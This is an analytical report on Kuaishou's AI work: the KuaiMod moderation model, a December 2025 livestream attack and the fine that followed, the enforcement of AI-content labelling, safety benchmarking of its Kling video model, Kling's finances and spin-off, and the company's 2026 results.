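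The team sampled 50,000 videos from a six-month period, including many that users had reported or disliked, and human moderators decided which ones broke the rules and how. A 20-billion-parameter model named YuanQi then wrote an explanation for each verdict and rearranged it into steps leading from the video to the verdict: describe the video, look for clear violations in the picture, title, on-screen text and speech, and check users' comments if the case is still uncertain. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter version of YuanQi on these examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimisation on pairs of right and wrong answers.

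After deployment, the team collects videos on which the model's judgment differs from the users'. Reviewers decide these cases, and a few hundred cases are enough for a daily update. If users complained about a video that broke no rule, the training example includes an explanation of why the video is acceptable. This should make it harder for a crowd to get a video removed just by disliking it.

On a test set of 1,000 Kuaishou videos, KuaiMod was right 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for the next-best method and 76.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper's figures imply that KuaiMod missed 65 of the 422 violating videos and wrongly flagged 11 of the 578 acceptable ones. The test was easier than real moderation because the team kept only videos on which annotators agreed, and took the acceptable ones from a queue of high-quality videos that almost nobody had disliked.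 Violations are also much rarer on a real platform. If one video in a hundred broke the rules, the same error rates would mean that more than two thirds of the flagged videos were acceptable.

In live experiments, Kuaishou ran KuaiMod only on videos with more than five reports, which raises the share of real violations among the videos checked. The platform then stopped recommending the ones KuaiMod classified as violations. The rate of user reports fell by 24 percent on one of Kuaishou's services and 19 percent on another, while the time people spent in the app barely changed. Part of the drop in reports is unsurprising, because the videos no longer recommended had already drawn several. This approach also doesn't help the first viewers, who have already seen the video.

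KuaiMod handles about 600,000 videos a day on 48 graphics cards. Kuaishou also uses KuaiMod's classifications to personalise recommendations. It can still show adults videos that are unsuitable for minors, but it blocks illegal or severely harmful videos for everyone.

### The attack of December 2025

At around 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, an automated attack flooded Kuaishou's livestreams with pornographic and violent material. It lasted about 90 minutes and involved thousands of videos, according to NBC Palm Springs' *China’s TikTok Rival Kuaishou Hit by Cyberattack That Flooded Platform With Porn* (2025). Kuaishou shut down all livestreaming, and service began to return at around 2 a.m., according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou’s Shares Slide After Hackers Flood Livestreams With Explicit Content*. The company's shares closed 3.5 percent lower the next day.

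The company blamed "black and gray market" actors, meaning organised online criminals, and went to the police. Caixin's *Kuaishou Halts Livestreams After Moderation Failure Floods Platform With Explicit Content* (2025) also cites Peng Gen, the head of a Beijing security firm, who saw management shortcomings and a slow emergency response to an attack that wasn't technically sophisticated. The delay may partly reflect the cost of turning off livestreaming, which brought in 27 percent of Kuaishou's revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

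On 6 February 2026, Beijing's internet regulator fined Kuaishou 119.1 million yuan ($17.1 million) for failing to fix security weaknesses and to stop illegal content promptly. It acted under the Cybersecurity Law and the Administrative Penalty Law, according to MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity, content lapses* (2026). *Kuaishou Fined US$16.5 Million Over Pornographic Livestreaming* (Guo, 2026) reports that the regulator also ordered the company to deal with the offending accounts and discipline the staff responsible.

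Kuaishou accepted the penalty, its third in six months according to Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). The earlier two were for harmful content on its list of trending searches and for unreasonable fees a subsidiary charged merchants. The February fine equals about eight hours of Kuaishou's 2024 revenue, so losing livestreaming for part of a night and having to discipline staff may have mattered more to the company.

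### Labels in practice

In the same month, the CAC announced that it had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illegal AI content and acted against over 13,000 accounts. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* names Douyin, WeChat and Weibo as the platforms involved and argues that China enforces its labelling rules poorly.

ChinaTalk compares the 540,000 items with the 34 million videos that people post on TikTok and the 100 million they post on Meta's services each day. The comparison proves little because neither company offers those services in mainland China, and total uploads don't show how many broke the rules. The article's better evidence is that its author easily found unlabelled AI videos on Chinese social media, although by browsing rather than counting. Clips from foreign generators such as Sora and Veo were popular there and carried no compatible metadata.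 Platforms also compete for users, so none wants to be the strictest.

ChinaTalk also criticises ByteDance for promoting downloads without watermarks. The labelling measures allow copies without a visible label on request, so this may be legal if ByteDance keeps the required records. It still weakens the system, because it lets the user, who is the person most likely to want the visible label removed, decide whether it appears.

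In March 2025 a CAC spokesperson said the rules were meant to end the misuse of generative AI, according to a China Daily report relayed by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Li (2025), deputy director of a policy institute at the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, defends the rules more fully. He argues that labels build trust and help the authorities trace who is responsible, and that companies need common standards and shared detection tools, which have to be introduced in stages. Some patience was reasonable when he wrote in September 2025, because the rules had just taken effect. But by February 2026, five months later, metadata from Chinese generators, at least, should have been working.

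### What Kuaishou publishes about Kling's safety

According to Caixin, Kuaishou's environmental, social and governance report for 2024 describes its moderation system. The KuaiMod paper gives error rates and includes a public test set. The Kling-Omni technical report has nothing comparable. The only safety measure it describes is a filter that kept sexual material out of the training data, and the model's preference training and evaluation dealt only with quality. Filtering the training data probably makes a model worse at producing pornography, but the report doesn't measure by how much. The filtering also doesn't help against fake news footage, which can look harmless.

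*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which appeared the month after Kling came out, collected 4,400 prompts for testing video models on 12 kinds of risk, including pornography, gore, discrimination, misinformation, copyright infringement and the misuse of public figures. One category, temporal risk, covers videos in which each frame is harmless but the sequence isn't. GPT-4 grades one frame per second, and in most categories its judgments correlated with those of human reviewers at above 0.8. Miao and colleagues found that no model was safest in every category, and that weaker models sometimes did better because they couldn't understand or produce what the prompt asked for. They warned that the risks would grow as models improved, and Kling has improved a lot since then.

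There is a good case for regulating a video model mainly through its output. Fraud that imitates a familiar face, fake news footage and sexual videos of real people all require someone to make a video and usually to show it to others. Reviews, labels and logs can interrupt this or help identify the person responsible. The interim measures also name most of the harms in T2VSafetyBench, so they cover more than politics.

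Critics see political control as the main purpose. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) calls this censorship "proactive and invisible", because an AI system doesn't produce what the state disapproves of. Its main example is the language model DeepSeek, but Kling's vague error messages also fit the description, since users never learned which rule they had broken. The prompts TechCrunch reported from its test were all political, so the test can't show whether Kuaishou cared more about politics than about other harms.

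The critics have a stronger point about incentives. Regulators punish failures they can see, such as 90 minutes of pornography on a platform with 416 million daily users. They are unlikely to notice a convincing fake of a private person made with Kling and sent to a few acquaintances, so Kuaishou has less reason to measure how often its filters would stop one. Its staff could run the T2VSafetyBench prompts through Kling, add a set of uploaded photos, and publish the share of harmful videos that get through, much as they did for KuaiMod.

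## Kling becomes a separate company, 2025 to 2026

Kuaishou has published much more about Kling's finances than about its safety, partly because the Hong Kong stock exchange requires listed companies to disclose large transactions. In 2026 Kuaishou began moving Kling into a separate company and sold about a sixth of that company to outside investors for $3 billion. It also hopes to list Kling in Hong Kong.

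### Who pays for Kling

Individual creators buy subscriptions that include a monthly allowance of credits. Each clip uses credits, and longer or higher-resolution clips use more. Businesses mostly pay for an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send Kling a request and get a video back. A company can then offer AI video in its app without training its own model.

At the end of 2025 Kling had more than 60 million users and over 30,000 business clients and developers, according to Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Ramps Up AI Commercialization as Kling Revenue Hits $150 Million* (2026). Its revenue for the year was 1.04 billion yuan, 0.7 percent of Kuaishou's total. That is about 17 yuan per user, so most users presumably paid nothing. In November, management had forecast just over $140 million for the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video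 Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million*.

Kling's growth sped up in early 2026. Kuaishou (2026) reported over 850 million yuan in revenue from Kling in the second quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier.

| Quarter | Kling's revenue (yuan) | Kuaishou's revenue (yuan) | Kling's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | over 300 million | 35.6 billion | 0.8% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 340 million | 39.6 billion | 0.9% |
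| First, 2026 | over 650 million | 33.7 billion | 1.9% |
| Second, 2026 | over 850 million | 35.5 billion | 2.4% |
| Third, 2026 | not disclosed | 31.6 billion | unknown |

Kuaishou also reports Kling's annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. This was $240 million at the end of 2025, over $300 million in January 2026 and about $500 million in March, though Kling has never earned $500 million in a year. At the exchange rate Kuaishou used in July, the March figure equals about 284 million yuan a month. Second-quarter revenue was 850 million yuan, or about 283 million a month. Kling therefore earned about as much per month from April to June as it had in March, and almost all of the second quarter's year-on-year growth had happened before April.

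Kling also loses a lot of money. Kuaishou's *Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions in Relation to the Subscription* (2026), a stock exchange filing, gives unaudited net losses of 0.5 billion yuan for 2024 and 1.9 billion for 2025, estimated as if Kling had already been a separate company. On the same basis, its 2025 revenue was about 1.1 billion yuan, so its costs were roughly 2.7 times its revenue.

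In August 2026 the business newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) published more detailed figures it had obtained in *冲刺“全球视频大模型第一股”！每经独家透视可灵AI* (2026). Kuaishou and Kling didn't answer its questions about the financial data. The newspaper reported that Kling lost more than 2 billion yuan over the five quarters to March 2026, most of which is the official loss for 2025. It also cited a person familiar with the company, who expected Kling to break even for the first time in the last quarter of 2028.

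Kling also depends on a few large customers. The API brought in about 60 percent of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 30 percent a year earlier. A handful of very large customers paid over 80 percent of API revenue, or nearly half of Kling's total. Eight of the ten largest API customers were foreign, and nearly 80 percent of all revenue came from abroad, where China's interim measures on generative AI do not apply. In April, revenue from three of the large foreign customers fell because of competition, which is consistent with the flat second quarter.

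Kling told the newspaper that the dependence is mutual, and that these customers are platforms serving countless small creators. But a platform can move all its creators to another model at once, which limits how much their number reduces Kling's risk. One investor expected customers to route requests between models when prices differ.

### The separation

On 11 May 2026, news outlets reported that Kuaishou wanted outside money for Kling and a separate listing. Kuaishou's *Voluntary Announcement* (2026), issued the next day, confirmed that the board was considering a restructuring but said the company had signed nothing. According to Bloomberg's *General Atlantic in Talks to Lead Round for China’s Kling AI* (2026), by mid-June Kuaishou was talking to the US investment firm General Atlantic about leading the round and had cut its target valuation from $20 billion to $18 billion to match what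 investors would pay. General Atlantic isn't on the final list of investors.

Kuaishou signed the agreements on 2 July, and investors committed 19 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) that day. The deal valued Kling at $15 billion before the investment and about $18 billion including the full round. That was 120 times Kling's 2025 revenue, or 36 times its annualised March revenue. Kuaishou cited both revenue figures to justify the price.

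Two more investors joined on 31 August and brought the round to its full 20.4 billion yuan ($3 billion), according to Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026). A state-backed Shanghai partnership invested the most, 1.69 billion yuan, and a national AI fund invested 1.4 billion. Tencent and Alibaba's cloud unit each invested 1.36 billion, although Alibaba sells competing video models, and Baidu invested 341 million. *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong* (Jiang, 2026) also names the film and television company Huace, a possible customer. The deal closed on 30 October, with about 19.8 billion yuan received, according to a DoNews column by 象先志 (2026), *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*.

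Once Kling has issued all the shares in its staff schemes, Kuaishou will own 68.33 percent, the investors 16.67 percent and the staff 15 percent. Kling's chief executive, Gai Kun, received 3 percent for free, and his shares carry ten votes each while he keeps the job. That gives him almost 24 percent of the votes and leaves Kuaishou with about 54 percent.

The investors can demand their money back if Kling hasn't listed by 30 October 2031, or up to a year later if an application is pending. Kling would then owe them what they paid plus 8 percent simple interest a year, which comes to about 28.6 billion yuan after five years. Lv (2026) reported in *China's Kuaishou to Spin Off Kling AI* that the parent company shares this liability, but the filing names only Kling's holding company and that company's subsidiaries. If Kling can't list, it may well be unable to pay, and Kuaishou might have to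 rescue it or lose it.

Investors can also demand repayment if Kling doesn't complete certain steps within nine months of the payment deadline (by about the end of July 2027). One of these steps is registering its AI models and algorithms with the authorities where the law requires it.

Kuaishou said the separation would let investors value Kling by itself and let the rest of the group use its money more efficiently. Insiders cited by Lv said it was necessary because of how much Kuaishou was spending on AI. One investor told 每日经济新闻 that Kling's losses would otherwise drag down the parent's accounts. That is only partly right, because Kuaishou still controls Kling and has to include its results in the group's, so the separation mainly changes who supplies the cash.

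### Competition and departures

OpenAI's closure of Sora early in 2026 helped Kling at first, because some of the demand moved to Chinese services, as 杨 reported. It was also a warning for Kling, since OpenAI gave up its video product despite being richer and better known. ByteDance then took the lead with Seedance. Short dramas are one of the main markets for AI video, and by November almost 95 percent of that industry used Seedance, according to 象先志.

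ByteDance can also spend far more. 象先志 puts its annual capital spending at about 200 billion yuan, against 26 billion planned at Kuaishou for 2026. Kuaishou's planned spending is more than double its 2025 total of about 11 billion yuan. Both companies' totals cover more than video, so they don't show how much more ByteDance spends on Seedance than Kuaishou does on Kling.

An investor who spoke to 每日经济新闻 under a pseudonym called Kling the largest of the second-tier video developers by revenue. He thought it still had room to grow because ByteDance has limited resources and puts its own products first. Another investor said copyright disputes had held back ByteDance's Seedance abroad, where Kling earns most of its money, but Kling would lose this advantage once ByteDance settled them.

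Kling could also lose market share while its revenue grows. The broker GF Securities estimates that AI video models earned $1.2 billion worldwide in 2025 and will earn $7.7 billion in 2026. Kling had about an eighth of the market in 2025. If it earns $500 million in 2026, its revenue will have more than tripled, but its share will have roughly halved.

Kling keeps losing the people who build its models. Zhang Di, who laid its technical foundations, left in 2025, and two core researchers, Wang Xintao and Wang Meng, reportedly left in August 2026. On 18 November, the day before Kuaishou's quarterly results, news broke that Li Han had also left. He had moved to Kling in late June to run its underlying models and algorithms. A day earlier, media had reported the departure of Liu Xiao, the head of Kling's commercial products, who had arrived in July (罗, 2026, *快手三季度亏损近10亿*).

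The July agreements were meant to prevent such departures. Kuaishou described the staff share schemes as a way to retain people, and the investors required key employees to sign agreements not to work for competitors for two years after leaving. It isn't public why Li and Liu left or whether they held any shares. A new head of models would normally need more than five months to change much, so Li's departure is probably better evidence about the organisation than about version 4.0.

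### AI in the main business

AI has probably earned Kuaishou more through advertising than through Kling, although Kling attracts most of the attention. Kuaishou's OneRec model picks videos in a single step, while older systems narrow down the choice through several models. The company has extended OneRec from videos to ads. Kuaishou (2025) estimated that large AI models, especially OneRec, had added 4 to 5 percent to domestic advertising revenue in the third quarter of 2025. That would be roughly 800 to 900 million yuan, nearly three times what Kling earned in the same quarter. The company didn't explain how it made the estimate.

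Advertisers also spent more than 3 billion yuan that quarter on ads with AI-generated material. A year later, over 90 percent of customers for Kuaishou's fully automatic tool category used it to place their ads. By then, a newer recommendation model, GoalRank, had increased short-video viewing time without using more computing power. These figures also come from Kuaishou.

Wanqing (万擎) is Kuaishou's platform for adapting and running AI models, offered to its own teams and outside customers. Its revenue grew by nearly 90 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to 第一财经's *快手Q3总收入316亿元，日活跃用户达4.17亿* (2026). Without a figure in yuan, it is impossible to tell how much money this represents. 象先志 counts Wanqing as part of Kling, which makes Kling's results for the quarter look better than the evidence supports.

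### The third quarter of 2026

Kuaishou's main business still shrank. The company's revenue fell by 11.1 percent to 31.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, and it lost 959 million yuan after a profit of 4.49 billion a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *从狂赚45亿到巨亏近10亿，互联网巨头股价大跌76%* (2026). Advertising revenue fell by 11.1 percent and livestreaming revenue by 19 percent. Research and development spending rose by 41.9 percent to 5.18 billion yuan, mainly because of Kling.

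Kling worsened Kuaishou's operating result for the quarter but probably didn't cause most of the 5.9 billion yuan decline. Gross profit fell by 4.2 billion yuan, while research spending rose by 1.5 billion, equal to about 25% of the decline. Kling's full effect is likely somewhat larger than the increase in research spending, since the cost of generating videos for customers reduces gross profit. Administrative costs also more than doubled, to 1.57 billion yuan, and Kuaishou didn't explain why.

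ByteDance also competes with Kuaishou for viewers through its app Douyin. Time spent on Douyin rose by 25 percent in August, while time spent on Kuaishou fell by 16 percent, according to Nomura figures that 象先志 cites. Less viewing reduces Kuaishou's income from ads and gifts to streamers, which pays for Kling.

Management argues that the heaviest spending is over. Chief executive Cheng Yixiao told analysts that Kling's billings, users and average revenue per paying user had all risen since the full release of version 4.0. Most of the year's capital spending fell in the first half, and Kling will lease more of its computing power from now on, according to 每日经济新闻's *快手三季报B面* (2026). Kuaishou also had 127.2 billion yuan in available funds at the end of September. Cheng spoke of "prudent financial discipline" on the call, according to the transcript in ITBear's *快手科技 Kuaishou Technology 2026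 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026).

Critics reply that outsiders cannot check what the spending on Kling is achieving. 凤凰网 points out that the segment containing Kling grew by only 1.5 percent. This is weak evidence, because falling e-commerce revenue in the same segment could hide a lot of growth at Kling. It is more worrying that brokers, according to 象先志, had expected Kling to earn about 850 million yuan again, which would be a second quarter without growth. Version 4.0 opened fully only after the quarter ended, so it couldn't have helped much.

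Kuaishou had published Kling's revenue a year earlier but left it out this time, although the figure would have settled the question. It also left out the average time users spend in the app and the value of goods sold on the platform, both of which were in the 2025 release. Companies sometimes disclose less before a share listing, but they usually find a way to publish good figures.

Kuaishou's shares fell 11.3 percent the next day to HK$20.42 ($2.60), according to Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026). A calculation shows that stock market investors now have little confidence in the price that Kling's investors paid. At a valuation of $18 billion, Kuaishou's 68.33 percent stake in Kling is worth $12.3 billion. The November column below assumes about 4.3 billion Kuaishou shares.

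| | 25 August 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou's market value | $18.3 billion | about $11.2 billion |
| Its stake in Kling, at the July price | $12.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| What is left for everything else | $6.0 billion | about −$1.1 billion |

Shareholders probably value Kling well below $18 billion, since the November figures would otherwise mean that an app with 417 million daily users has a negative value. The July investors also got the right to their money back with interest, which Kuaishou's stake doesn't include, so the price they paid overstates what Kuaishou's own shares in Kling are worth.

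象先志 reports that Kling plans to apply for a Hong Kong listing in early 2027, although in August a person close to the company told 每日经济新闻 that no date had been set. The prospectus will have to include audited accounts, which should show whether Kling's revenue really stopped growing in the spring of 2026.
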